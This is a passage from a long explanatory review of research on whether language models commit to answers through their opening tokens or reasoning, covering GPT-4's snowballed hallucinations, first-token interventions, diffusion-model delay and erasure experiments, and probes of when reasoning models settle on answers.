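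Answering the senator question requires going through every senator from a state, while checking the model's claim only requires recalling where one of them studied. Answering the flight question requires searching for a route, while checking the claim only requires looking for one flight on a list. The separate question also supplies the number, person or flight to check, which the model would otherwise have to find. The test therefore shows that GPT-4 could have caught the false claim, but not whether it could have avoided the wrong opening. John P. Hale is a better example than the primes of the model having the relevant fact as it wrote, because GPT-4 named his real college in the same answer that added a false one. Even so, it may not have been able to review all of New Hampshire's senators before its first word.

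A model that tends to answer "No" would also seem to recognize false claims, so the test needs true claims as a control. These would be simple to build from the original examples. GPT-4's false factors for 9677 multiply to 9685, so a model that denies that 13 divides 9677 should confirm that 13 divides 9685. Real flights from the list and colleges that senators did attend could also supply true claims. Recognition would then be measured by how much more often a model rejects false claims than true ones.

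Sok and colleagues ran a similar experiment, although it tests the beginnings of answers rather than complete claims. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about places, and started the answer to each question with either its own correct first token or its partner's. Each token was therefore right for one question and wrong for the other, so any general bias toward certain tokens would cancel out. They chose questions where the correct token was not among the model's likely choices, and in the main comparison the model had given the two tokens similar probabilities. They then measured how confidently the model continued, using entropy, which is low when the model concentrates its probability on a few next tokens.

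The models changed their original answer about as often with the wrong token as with the right one. But they continued more confidently from the right token on 66.7% of questions for Llama 3.1 8B, 65.0% for Llama 3.1 70B, 64.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 60.0% for Gemma 3 12B, where chance would give 50%. If a model recognises the right token on a share r of the questions and favours either token equally often on the rest, it will favour the right one on r + (1 − r)/2 of all questions. These results therefore correspond to an r between 20% and 33%. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the models recognise the right token much less often than 87% of the time.

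The models did worse when the right start was compared with the answer they would otherwise have given. In another test, on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers forced the response to begin with each letter and digit in turn. On questions where the model's own first character was wrong, the correct character led to a more confident continuation than the typical alternative 82.7% of the time, but a more confident one than the model's own choice only 39.9% of the time. At least one of the 36 responses was correct for 64.2% of all questions, but using the model's probabilities to choose among them raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%.

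### Errors as guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models hallucinate because training leaves them uncertain about many facts and developers then grade them in a way that rewards guessing. The opening of an answer plays no special part in this account. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI. *Nature* published a version in May 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which makes the same argument.

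They start from the difference between producing a statement and judging one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones like those in the training text and half are random errors. To use a language model as the judge, they accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that the model's rate of error when it writes has a lower bound:

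error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated at that threshold. They argue that ordinary pretraining makes δ small. Birthdays are a good illustration because each has 364 wrong dates for one right one. If a well-calibrated base model misjudged 10% of the birthday statements in the test, at least about 19.7% of the birthdays it wrote would be wrong. Producing valid text is in this sense harder than judging it, which gives another reason why a model could reject a claim that it had made itself.

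The errors in judgement come partly from facts that follow no pattern and seldom appear in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in that text, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. They reject the idea that hallucinations come from openings the model can't complete truthfully. They argue that writing one word at a time is no more significant statistically for a model than speaking one word at a time is for a person.

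They add that this holds when we ignore computation, but computation matters a lot for the prime and flight questions. GPT-4 got most of those right when it reasoned first, without receiving any new facts. Kalai and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and found the single D. They classify the miscounting as a weakness of the model rather than a missing fact. Rare facts can't explain all the senator errors either, since the web text that Ravichander and colleagues searched often contained the correct colleges.

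The second half of the argument concerns grading. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, any guess with some chance of being right has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model that a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, for a stated confidence level t. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

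p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. An answer with a 57% chance of being right would have an expected score of 0.57 under the usual grading and −3.3 under this one, so the model should decline to give it.

Guessing could also explain GPT-4's default on the primes. Only about 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, so a model that can't identify primes and always answers "No" would be right about 89% of the time on random numbers in that range. Guessing is a less obvious explanation for "Yes" on the senator questions, unless people mostly ask such questions when the answer is yes.

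The probability measurements fit this account better than the title *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* suggests. In all 16 models that Sok and colleagues tested, the entropy of the first token helped predict whether the answer would be wrong, with an AUC between 0.63 and 0.83. The models tended to be less certain when starting a wrong answer than a right one, as we'd expect if many of the wrong answers were guesses. A guess can still draw on partial information, which would explain why models favour the right start more often than chance. If grading rewards definite answers, chat training might well teach a model to put more probability on its best guess. Yeom and colleagues observed this increase, but nobody in these studies tested whether grading caused it.

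## Do the opening words cause what follows, or only show it?

The first two views predict the same thing in an ordinary response. If GPT-4 writes "No" and then gives factors for 9677, the "No" may have led to the factorisation, or whatever favoured "No" in its activations may have led to both. To tell which, an experimenter has to change the written token, keep everything before it the same, and see whether the rest of the answer agrees with the new token or the old one.

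Ordinary chat models make this possible. In a transformer that writes from left to right, the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point. Replacing "No" with "Yes" leaves the activations for the question exactly as they were, and later tokens can still draw on them. If they contain a decision, it survives the swap. The effect of the opening is then

effect = P(final Yes | opening set to "Yes") − P(final Yes | opening set to "No")

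The difference is 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94 for the invented model that keeps to its opening 97% of the time. It would be close to zero for a model that had already decided on its answer and reversed any opening that disagreed with it.

| What the experimenter changes | If the written words are the cause | If they only show an earlier decision |
|---|---|---|
| The opening | The answer follows the new opening | The model returns to its original answer |
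| A token partway through | The likely answers can shift abruptly | The likely answers stay the same |
| When the model fixes its answer, but not where it appears | The answer can change | The answer stays the same |
| The reasoning, swapped for text supporting another answer | The answer follows the new reasoning | The answer stays the same |

The prefilling experiments by Qi and colleagues showed that the opening words have a large effect on whether a model refuses. For factual questions, supplying the correct first token also gives the model a hint, so a fairer test uses openings that the model is likely to produce on its own.

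### Ten openings for the same question

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) took the ten most probable first tokens for each question and continued each one by greedy decoding. The model's activations before the first token are the same for all ten responses, so any difference between the responses comes from that token. Most of the models were base models, including Google's PaLM-2 Large.

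PaLM-2 Large was asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year. Its greedy response began with his full name and gave the answer "odd", while a response that began with "He" gave the answer "even", although neither opening states an answer. Two other responses first gave his birth year, 1964, and then correctly called it even.

Another question asked for the price of 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price, which comes to $64. Of the five responses the paper prints, four give $60, in wordings from a bare number to "If Kylar buys 16 glasses, he will pay $60". Only the response that begins "We can calculate" works through the sum and reaches $64. When the model answered directly, a new opening changed the wording but not the answer, as the second view predicts, whereas the opening that led the model to reason changed the answer too.

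To pick one of the ten responses without knowing the right answer, Wang and Zhou measured how clearly the model preferred each token of its final answer to the runner-up:

Δ = average over the answer's tokens of P(most probable token) − P(second most probable token)

Choosing the response with the highest Δ raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 34.8% to 63.2%. Accuracy rose from 9.9% to 25.1% for the base version of Mistral-7B, and from 31.2% to 38.2% for the instruction-tuned version, which already reasoned more often. When Wang and Zhou checked PaLM-2 Large's first 100 GSM8K questions by hand, 88% of the chosen responses contained a chain of thought. Much of the first token's effect probably came from changing whether the model reasoned at all. The gains depend on the selection rule, so they don't show how often a different first token changes the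 answer.

Sampling ten complete responses from PaLM-2 Large and taking the most common answer reached only 40.6% accuracy, because the model usually began with a direct answer. Changing a later token could be too late. In one example, a response that had begun with the wrong answer, "5", was much less likely to reach the right one.

### Tokens where the likely answer changes

Bigelow and colleagues looked for such turning points throughout a response. They applied their resampling method to GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, with 30 examples from each. At every position they tried up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations from each, and used a statistical model to find abrupt shifts in the distribution of outcomes. The share of responses with at least one shift varied widely:

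| Task | Responses with an abrupt shift |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 43% |
| Questions that require combining facts (HotpotQA) | 32% |
| Multiple-choice maths problems (AQuA) | 30% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 27% |
| Short stories with two possible endings | 7% |
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up | 0% |

The model reasoned before answering on all the tasks except the stories, and many of the shifts came well after the opening. In one HotpotQA response, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model had to name an actress born on 19 June 1972. It wrote "Mia", for Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. After that, almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara, but replacing "Mia" with "Robin" led to very different answers. Since the text before that token was the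 same in both cases, the token caused the difference. The model later placed Sara in a film she was not in, but its answer had already settled by then, so this second error only followed from the first.

In one maths problem, the model's most likely answer depended on whether it wrote an opening bracket or the word "by". Neither indicates a particular answer, so the choice between them seems unlikely to reflect a decision the model had already made.

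With only 30 continuations, some apparent shifts are noise. If the true share of an answer is 50%, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 percentage points. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 continuations per alternative, which cuts the error to about 3.5 points. They used 100 MMLU questions and two 8-billion-parameter models, one of them a reasoning model. The curves became smooth except for sharp changes at a few points. The noise shrank almost exactly as sampling theory predicts, so most of the smaller jumps in low-sample curves are sampling error rather than evidence that the model is sensitive to every token.

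But a smooth curve doesn't prove that the tokens there have no effect. Suppose a model opens with "No" 99% of the time and "Yes" 1% of the time, and its final answer matches its opening 97% of the time in either case. Writing "No" raises the probability of a final No from about 0.961 (0.99 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.03) to 0.97, so the curve moves by less than one point. Yet replacing "No" with "Yes" would lower that probability by 94 points, and the 5% cutoff would exclude "Yes" from the test. Resampling can therefore miss the effect of a near-certain opening, such as the wrong answers GPT-4 opens with on the flight puzzles.

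### Choices made by writing them down

The design of an experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) rules out the possibility that the model decided before it began writing. Researchers showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. Until the model wrote something, every branch had the same text and therefore the same activations, so no branch could contain a choice that the others lacked. Once the model had written a choice, its later preference matched that choice in about 99% of the branches. Any favourite the model already had was common to every branch, so it can't explain why later preferences differed. Sampling a token created the choice, and the model then kept to it. We should expect a weaker effect on factual questions, because this task had no right answer that could lead the model away from its first choice.

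Models also stick with an answer more when it is presented as their own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), models answered a question, then saw their answer when they had to answer again. They tended to keep it, but this bias largely disappeared when the researchers labeled the answer as coming from another model of similar size. If models were only staying consistent with the text they were given, this label should have mattered much less. However, the test used two separate prompts, and the effect may differ within a single response, where the text has no such label.

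Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually have some plan before they speak. Someone who meant to say that Billy woke up in a "hotel" but said "hole" probably wouldn't change the story to fit, but a language model might. They suggest that language models decide what to say as they write.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a counterexample in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They built an approximate copy of the model from features, which are units that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced how the features affected one another, then tested the results by changing features in the original model. When the model had to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began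 the second line.

When the researchers suppressed those features and added one for "green", the probabilities for the last word of the line changed. The same intervention had no effect at any other token. This avoids the main problem with the earlier steering experiments, in which the steering continued while the model wrote its answer. Here a change made before the line affected its ending, so the model had partly chosen the last word in advance. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined, but their method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts, so they can't say how common such planning is. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also describes a case in which the pressure to finish a grammatical sentence that the model had already begun delayed its refusal.

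### Fixing the answer later without moving it

Asking an ordinary model to put its answer after its reasoning moves the answer to a later place on the page and also gives the model more of its own text to draw on when it chooses the answer. Researchers can separate these two changes by using masked diffusion language models, which start with a page of blank positions and fill them in over many steps, usually starting with the tokens they are most confident about. Such a model can therefore write its answer first even when the answer appears at the bottom of the page.

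In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked three models to give either the reasoning or the answer first on GSM8K and two other sets of questions. Putting the answer first lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, by up to 67% in relative terms. The relative drop was at most 14% for LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model trained from scratch, and up to about 46% for Dream-7B, a diffusion model built from a left-to-right model.

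LLaDA could put the answer at the top and still fill it in late. It fixed the answer at about step 10 of 256 on the easiest arithmetic problems and at about step 203 on the hardest. Those late answers were nearly all wrong, so filling in the answer late was not enough when the model couldn't do the calculation. The models also differ in much besides writing order, so this comparison alone can't show that the order caused the differences in accuracy.

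Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, kept the page the same and changed only when the model filled in the answer. They turned 640 GSM8K questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. Each page had 280 blank positions for reasoning, followed by one for the answer (A, B, C or D). Without intervention, the models filled in the answer almost immediately. LLaDA-8B typically did so about 2% of the way through, when most of the reasoning was still blank.

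In the main condition, the researchers kept the answer position blank until step 140, about halfway through. In the control condition, they did the same to one reasoning token, chosen because the model would otherwise have filled it in at nearly the same step as the answer. The table gives the accuracy in each condition, with 90% confidence intervals for the difference.

| Model | No delay | One reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed | Gain over control, in points |
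|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 2.5 (1.1 to 4.1) |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% | 2.2 (0.6 to 3.9) |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% | 13.9 (11.1 to 16.7) |

In both conditions the answer stays at the bottom of the page, the model can't fill one position until the same step, and it fills in the same number of tokens at each step. The researchers supply no part of the answer. The gain therefore can't come from a better layout or from delaying an arbitrary token. By the researchers' measure, the control was also the greater disturbance, displacing more of the model's other choices than the answer delay did.

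The answer can't change after the model fills it in, so these gains come from what the model could read when it chose, rather than from how it explained its choice afterwards. If the model had settled its answer at the start, it should choose the same option at step 140. LLaDA-8B did so on 92.8% of the questions and Dream-7B on 75.3%, so waiting made no difference for most questions. When waiting did change the answer, it usually helped. Dream-7B changed 18.0% of its answers from wrong to right and 3.6% from right to wrong.

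The reserved answer position made the models answer unusually early, which limits how widely this result applies. In ordinary responses to competition maths problems, LLaDA-8B fixed its answer about 23% of the way through and Dream-7B about 42%. The answer may also be a more influential token than the reasoning token in the control. Yeom and colleagues suggest testing this by delaying other influential tokens.

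Ordinary responses also provide some evidence. On 1,069 GSM8K questions, making LLaDA-8B work roughly from left to right raised its accuracy from 76.9% to 82.5%. The change corrected 59.5% of the errors in which the model had originally fixed its answer before most of the reasoning, and 16.4% of its other errors. The two groups of questions may differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled delay.

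### Erasing the answer but keeping the reasoning

After an answer is erased, the text around it can lead a model to write it again. Liao and Li (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the State*, tested this with Dream, LLaDA and a newer model, iLLaDA, on 150 HotpotQA questions with multiple-choice answers. The models began without the relevant evidence. The researchers inserted it at step 20 of 32, after the models had chosen an answer, and at step 24 erased either the answer alone or both the answer and the reasoning.

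Given correct evidence, the models were right 41.3% of the time if the researchers erased nothing, 55.6% if they erased the answer, and 96.7% if they erased both the answer and the reasoning. Without useful evidence, erasing both left the models right only 33.6% of the time, so starting again doesn't explain the improvement. When the evidence was false, erasing both led the models to adopt the false answer 90.0% of the time. The old reasoning had largely kept the models from following the evidence, whether it was true or false.

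These models work from the visible text at each step, so once the answer was gone, the earlier choice could survive only in the written reasoning. Liao and Li also replaced the reasoning with text from a run that had received the opposite evidence. This moved the new answer 28.3 percentage points further towards that run's answer than inserting the same tokens in shuffled order did. The reasoning therefore both preserved an earlier choice and caused the new answer. The effect varied between models. On 100 questions with free-form answers, erasing the reasoning as well as the answer gave an extra gain of 46 points in LLaDA and 63 in iLLaDA, but only 1 in Dream, after allowing for the effect of starting again.

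A written token can determine the answer when the model could plausibly have written a different one, or when another opening would have led it to reason. When several openings all lead to $60, the opening only reflects an answer the model would have reached anyway. GPT-4's "No" when asked whether 9677 is prime may have reflected an earlier choice and still caused the false factorisation. Testing this would require starting the response with "Yes" and checking whether GPT-4 still offered factors, which none of these studies did.

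## Does reasoning first free the model from its opening?

A model that reasons before it answers can try the divisions before saying whether 9677 is prime. In 2023, asking GPT-4 to reason first removed most of its errors on the questions about primes, senators and flights. Reasoning models now do this by default, so if the problem came only from having to answer immediately, it should largely have disappeared.

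Reasoning first may move the model's commitment to an answer rather than remove it. The reasoning also has an opening, and a model could settle on an answer a few sentences in and use the rest to justify it. Any response that ends in an answer has to commit to one somewhere, so what matters is how much the reasoning contributes before that point and whether the model can still change a wrong answer afterward.

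### Answers that form during the reasoning

Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Before the reasoning began, their probes predicted the model's answers with an AUC above 0.9 on Anachronisms, but on the other three tasks the AUC was considerably lower than in the small chat models, where the probes had worked well. Steering also hardly affected the model. The researchers suggest that a model like this mostly works out its answer in the reasoning, because reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that leads to right answers.

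The Anachronisms result is hard to interpret because the probe could detect an early answer, but steering failed to change it. Cox and colleagues speculate that the final answer depends less on the early leaning than on what the model goes on to write. But they also concede that their method may be too weak to control a reasoning model, and failed steering is weaker evidence than successful steering. They also give a reason to expect early decisions in such models. A model with limited room to think benefits from reasoning less when it is already confident, and from discounting reasoning that contradicts a confident first impression. This saves effort when the first impression is right, but makes a wrong one hard to correct.

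*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) supports the idea that GPT-OSS-20B works out its answers as it writes. The paper follows the model through MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-level maths problems. Almost all responses begin with no answer clearly ahead. Many then go straight to the final answer, but in a good proportion the model first favours one or more other answers fairly confidently, with an average likelihood of 0.69, and later drops them.

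In *Why2Speak*, the decision becomes readable even later. Qwen3-8B reads part of a group conversation and decides whether an assistant should speak now, for example to correct a deadline everyone has got wrong, or stay silent. Reasoning clearly changed the model's decisions, but did not always improve them. With reasoning off, the model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Turning reasoning on reduced this to 23.2%, but raised the share of useful moments it missed from 2.6% to 57.9%.

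Through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, probes did little better than a classifier given only the text, but their AUC reached 0.976 at the end. After the researchers fine-tuned the same model to decide without reasoning, a probe at the end of the prompt reached an AUC of 0.997.

The late jump may partly reflect a conclusion that the model has just written or is about to write, as in the puzzles of Han and colleagues. The test also used only 196 examples, each with three lines of context. On full conversations, the probe did somewhat better than the text-only classifier even before the reasoning began, so the decision may sometimes be partly formed by then.

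A second experiment in *Why2Speak* tests whether the content of the reasoning matters. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Much of the effect of cutting it off therefore came from disturbing the format, which pushed the model back towards its default of speaking every time. The modest difference of 12.6 points is a better estimate of what the first half of the real reasoning contributed.

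### Reasoning after the last change of answer

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, looked for the point at which reasoning stops changing the answer. They interrupted the reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer at once. This gives a series of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer with no reasoning at all. The last change comes at

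t* = max { i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁ }

and any tokens after it leave the forced answer as it was. They report that Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

Those averages cover four very different tasks. The table gives the results before smoothing. The first column of figures shows the range across five models, one of which was tested at two levels of reasoning effort. The other two columns are for Qwen3-4B.

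| Task | Answer never changed | Changes per query | Tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 87–99% | 0.2 | 647 |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% | 0.9 | 148 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 50–68% | 3.6 | 555 |
| Maths problems with numeric answers | 8–31% | 7.2 | 847 |

The models did seem to "decide early" when they chose a tool. They nearly always kept the choice they would have made without reasoning, as we might expect from the probes that predicted tool calls in advance. The phrase doesn't fit the maths problems well, because the models seldom kept the answer they would have given without reasoning, and Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed about seven times per problem.

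The two figures also depend on how Datta and colleagues processed the answers. A forced answer often changes for a sentence or two and then changes back, so they smoothed each series by accepting a new answer only after it had held for several sentences. The 760-token figure matches the smoothed series. Without smoothing, and with each task weighted equally, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in about 43% of queries and wrote about 549 tokens after the last change.

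The token averages also appear to leave out queries in which the answer never changed. If those queries were included, nearly all the reasoning about tools would count as coming after the last change, but the paper puts that share at 41%. Without them, the average of 647 tokens for tool choice would be based on only about 23 of 1,000 queries. But it would also omit the queries where reasoning did least, because the model gave the same answer with no reasoning at all.

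Agents choosing actions also mix real deliberation with surplus text. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), the model's preferred action changed an average of 6.0 times before it settled, and a median of 50.6% of the reasoning, or 524 tokens, came afterwards. Sentences that read the state of the world made up 68% of the text before the model settled and 29% after, so the model seems to have gathered most of its information before settling.

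Reasoning after a model's last change of answer may still test that answer rather than just explain it. Researchers can identify the last change only in hindsight, and the answer stays the same whether the model checks it and finds nothing wrong or merely defends it. Suppose a model leans towards "prime" when it sees 9677 and then divides by all 25 primes up to 97. Its answer never changes, but without those divisions it would be a guess. On 8633, which is 89 × 97, a model following the same procedure would lean towards "prime" through 23 divisions and switch at the 24th.

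Stopping the model early gives a better idea of how often the remaining reasoning matters. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to predict when the current answer would match the final one, and ended the reasoning at that point. On Qwen3-4B, this saved 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by less than 2%, while saving 1,000 tokens on the maths problems lowered it by about 4%. Most of the late reasoning was therefore unnecessary on these questions, though a few answers depended on it.

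### An answer within reach but not yet worked out

Forcing an answer halfway through a calculation may interrupt the model too soon, so Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, let it continue. They cut each response at every tenth of its length, sampled eight continuations from each cut, and counted the answer as within reach once six or seven of the eight were correct, depending on the model. Across two Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, and GPT-OSS-120B, between 52% and 88% of the reasoning tokens came after this point. The highest shares were on programming tasks.

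The continuations also contain reasoning, so these figures don't mean that the model could have skipped 52% to 88% of its reasoning. On MATH-500, the continuations were about 1.05 times as long as the part of the original response they replaced, so one that started from the 10% mark still went through roughly all of the remaining work. Wang and Zhu's method can finish sooner by running continuations in parallel, but it writes 3.6 to 5 times as many tokens in total on these problems.

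Even the first tenth of the reasoning added little on MATH-500. Starting eight responses from scratch scored only 1.4 points lower than continuing from the 10% mark. This suggests that the model could already reach many of the answers before it wrote anything, which mostly means that it is good at these problems. Early reasoning appeared to matter more on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where a vote among eight complete responses scored 14 to 20 points below the early-stopping method. But that seems to put the vote at least 10 points below a single complete response, which is strange because both come from the same models.

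When Wang and Zhu forced an answer at the 10% mark, it was often wrong. With Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, the forced answer failed on 208 of 500 problems even though at least six continuations succeeded. Asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, the model gave 50 instead of −50. On a problem that applies f(x) = 2ˣ four times, starting from 1, and then takes the square root, it gave 4, the value after two applications, instead of 256.

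Wang and Zhu conclude that the model knows the answer before it can state it. They explain the gap by the words that force the answer, which push the model away from the text it would otherwise have written, and they prove that

P(correct | free) − P(correct | forced) ≤ d(free, forced)

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The inequality is true whatever causes the gap. It would hold equally if the model had not yet done the calculation, which is the simpler reading of an answer of 4 to a problem whose next steps lead to 256.

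A model may also reach the correct answer and not give it in the end. Wang and Zhu found 29 problems that Qwen3-8B got wrong when it reasoned at length but got right with the early-stopping method. In each one, the full response first produced the correct answer and then replaced it, so the model had not committed to that answer, and more reasoning made the result worse. The model also scored 76% on MATH-500 with thinking on and 90% with it off, so these were not isolated cases.

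### Settling early on a wrong path

Because Wang and Zhu count only correct continuations, they cannot detect a model that commits early to a mistake. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, looked for this directly. They gave nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions in maths, science and programming, and recorded how uncertain the model was at each token of its reasoning. One of their five signals is entropy:

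Hₜ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

summed over the most probable tokens at position t. They then trained a simple classifier to predict a wrong final answer from the first 128 tokens, the first 256, and so on up to 2,048, and compared each result with what it could do with the whole response.

In what they call committed failure, the classifier does best when given only an early part of the reasoning, and adding later tokens makes it worse. In persistent uncertainty, it keeps improving as tokens are added, through to the end. Their predictions about these patterns held in 20 of 23 combinations of model and question set. They interpret the early peak as the point where the model commits to a path, after which its uncertainty no longer helps much in predicting whether it will fail.

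However, the peak was measured across a whole set of responses, so it can't show on its own that any one response could no longer be corrected. To find out, the researchers would have to continue a response differently from that point. Several of their features are also averages over all the tokens so far, so later tokens could dilute an early warning sign even if the model could still change its answer.

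The distinction still has a practical use. A common way to reduce errors is to sample several complete responses and take the most frequent answer. Thoria and colleagues point out that this fails when the model reaches the same wrong answer each time. If each response has a 90% chance of ending in that answer, a majority of five will be wrong 99% of the time, and their agreement will look like confidence. When the model is uncertain throughout, its responses disagree, and the vote is more informative.

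Each response starts with newly sampled tokens, so if one unlucky token had sent the reasoning the wrong way, many of the other responses would have avoided the error. An error that returns in nearly every response must come from what the responses share, which is the question and the model. An early leaning or a gap in ability therefore explains repeated failure better than consistency with an accidental opening does.

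The car-wash question looks like an error of this kind, since Qwen3-8B nearly always recommended walking. Jo describes the reasoning that follows an early answer as advocacy, because each step makes sense but all of them support a conclusion already fixed. The model lists the relevant factors and weighs them. Sometimes it mentions that the car has to be at the car wash, but doesn't use this in its answer.

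But this is one question put to one open model, and a model that failed to infer that the car has to be there would give much the same responses. It would recommend walking however late it chose its answer. The responses that mention the premise and still recommend walking are better evidence of commitment, though a model can mention a fact without inferring its consequence. Adding a sentence halfway through the reasoning to state that the car has to be there could distinguish the two explanations. The model should then switch to driving if it had only missed the inference, but keep recommending walking if it had committed to that answer.

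### Telling a sound answer from a stuck one

A model's answer may stay the same because it is right, or because nothing the model writes will now change it. Forced answers and probes give the same result in both cases, so an experimenter has to give the model a good reason to abandon a wrong answer and a bad reason to abandon a right one. A model that reasons well should change only the wrong answer, and a model that can no longer change its answer should keep both. Changing both would mean that the model follows whatever text is in its context.

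Cox and colleagues edited their chat models' reasoning to give them bad reasons for changing their answers. The models abandoned more than half of their correct answers on Anachronisms, so if anything they changed their answers too easily. The experiment used only correct answers, so it can't show whether the models would have accepted a valid correction to a wrong one.

The clearest case of a stuck answer among these studies comes from Liao and Li's experiment with diffusion models. After a model had answered wrongly, the researchers gave it correct evidence. Many of the wrong answers did not change, even though the models could use that evidence once the researchers had erased the earlier answer and reasoning.

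The evidence for reasoning models is less direct. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested a very small reasoning model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on competition maths. The model's errors often appeared early and spread through steps that were coherent with one another, much as in snowballing. But the model could sometimes still reach the right answer from the same intermediate state, so at least some of those errors were not final when they appeared.

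Thoria and colleagues cite two other studies that suggest answers become harder to change as the reasoning goes on. In one, Zur and colleagues altered a model's activations and found that this worked best before the model had committed to an answer. In the other, Ye and colleagues corrupted individual reasoning steps and placed a "reasoning horizon" 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning. Neither result alone distinguishes sound answers from stuck ones, because a correct and well-supported answer should also be hard to change near the end.

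The missing experiment would insert a valid correction after a reasoning model had kept to a wrong answer for several hundred tokens, and count how often the final answer changed. Inserting equally fluent but invalid objections to right answers would show whether the changes depended on the correction being valid or just on its being the latest text. An ordinary model can't drop its earlier reasoning as the diffusion models did, so the correction would have to outweigh everything it had already written in support of the mistake.

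## Do errors multiply more in larger models and longer answers?

Some results so far seem to count against larger models. GPT-4 did worse than ChatGPT on the snowballing questions in 2023, and commitment failures make up a growing share of errors as models get bigger. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) goes further and claims that hallucinations snowball faster in bigger models. On this account, a large model starts a long answer more accurately than a small one but loses accuracy faster as it writes.

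The paper is a preprint by a single author, Chakrabarti, at a company called Obviously Wrong. Chakrabarti tested eleven open models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Without reasoning first, the models wrote long factual answers to prompts from three benchmarks, FActScore (biographies), LongFact++ (a wide range of topics) and WildHallucinations (subjects that users had raised with real chatbots). Anthropic's Claude then divided each answer into claims and checked them against web pages. Chakrabarti leaves a human check of Claude's verdicts to later work.

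A longer answer will tend to contain more errors even if none of them leads to another. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for this baseline. If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, its chance of having made no mistakes falls to s after

H = ln s / ln p

steps. With p at 0.99, the chance falls to one half after about 69 steps, and with p at 0.999, after about 693. Errors multiply only if one error makes later ones more likely than this baseline implies.

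### Disagreement with a stronger model

To study how errors spread, Chakrabarti compared each model M with a stronger reference model O, usually the largest in the same family. Both read the same text, and for each possible next token x the disagreement is

δ(x) = ln P_M(x) − ln P_O(x)

Averaged over the tokens that M might write, δ is the KL divergence of M from O. The average of its square splits into two parts:

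E[δ²] = KL(P_M ‖ P_O)² + Var[δ]

The first part is the squared bias, and the second is the variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk. In an invented example, M gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, while O gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The disagreements are −0.47 and 0.92, which average 0.22. The squared bias is 0.05 and the variance is 0.48, so the variance makes up 91% of the total.

Chakrabarti tracked these quantities around the first false claim in an answer, using Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters and Qwen3-14B as the reference. At the start of the claim, the model's uncertainty (entropy) and its disagreement with the reference both jumped. The jump in entropy halved in less than one token. The average disagreement took 2.5 to 3.1 tokens to halve, and the standard deviation took 3.4 to 4.6.

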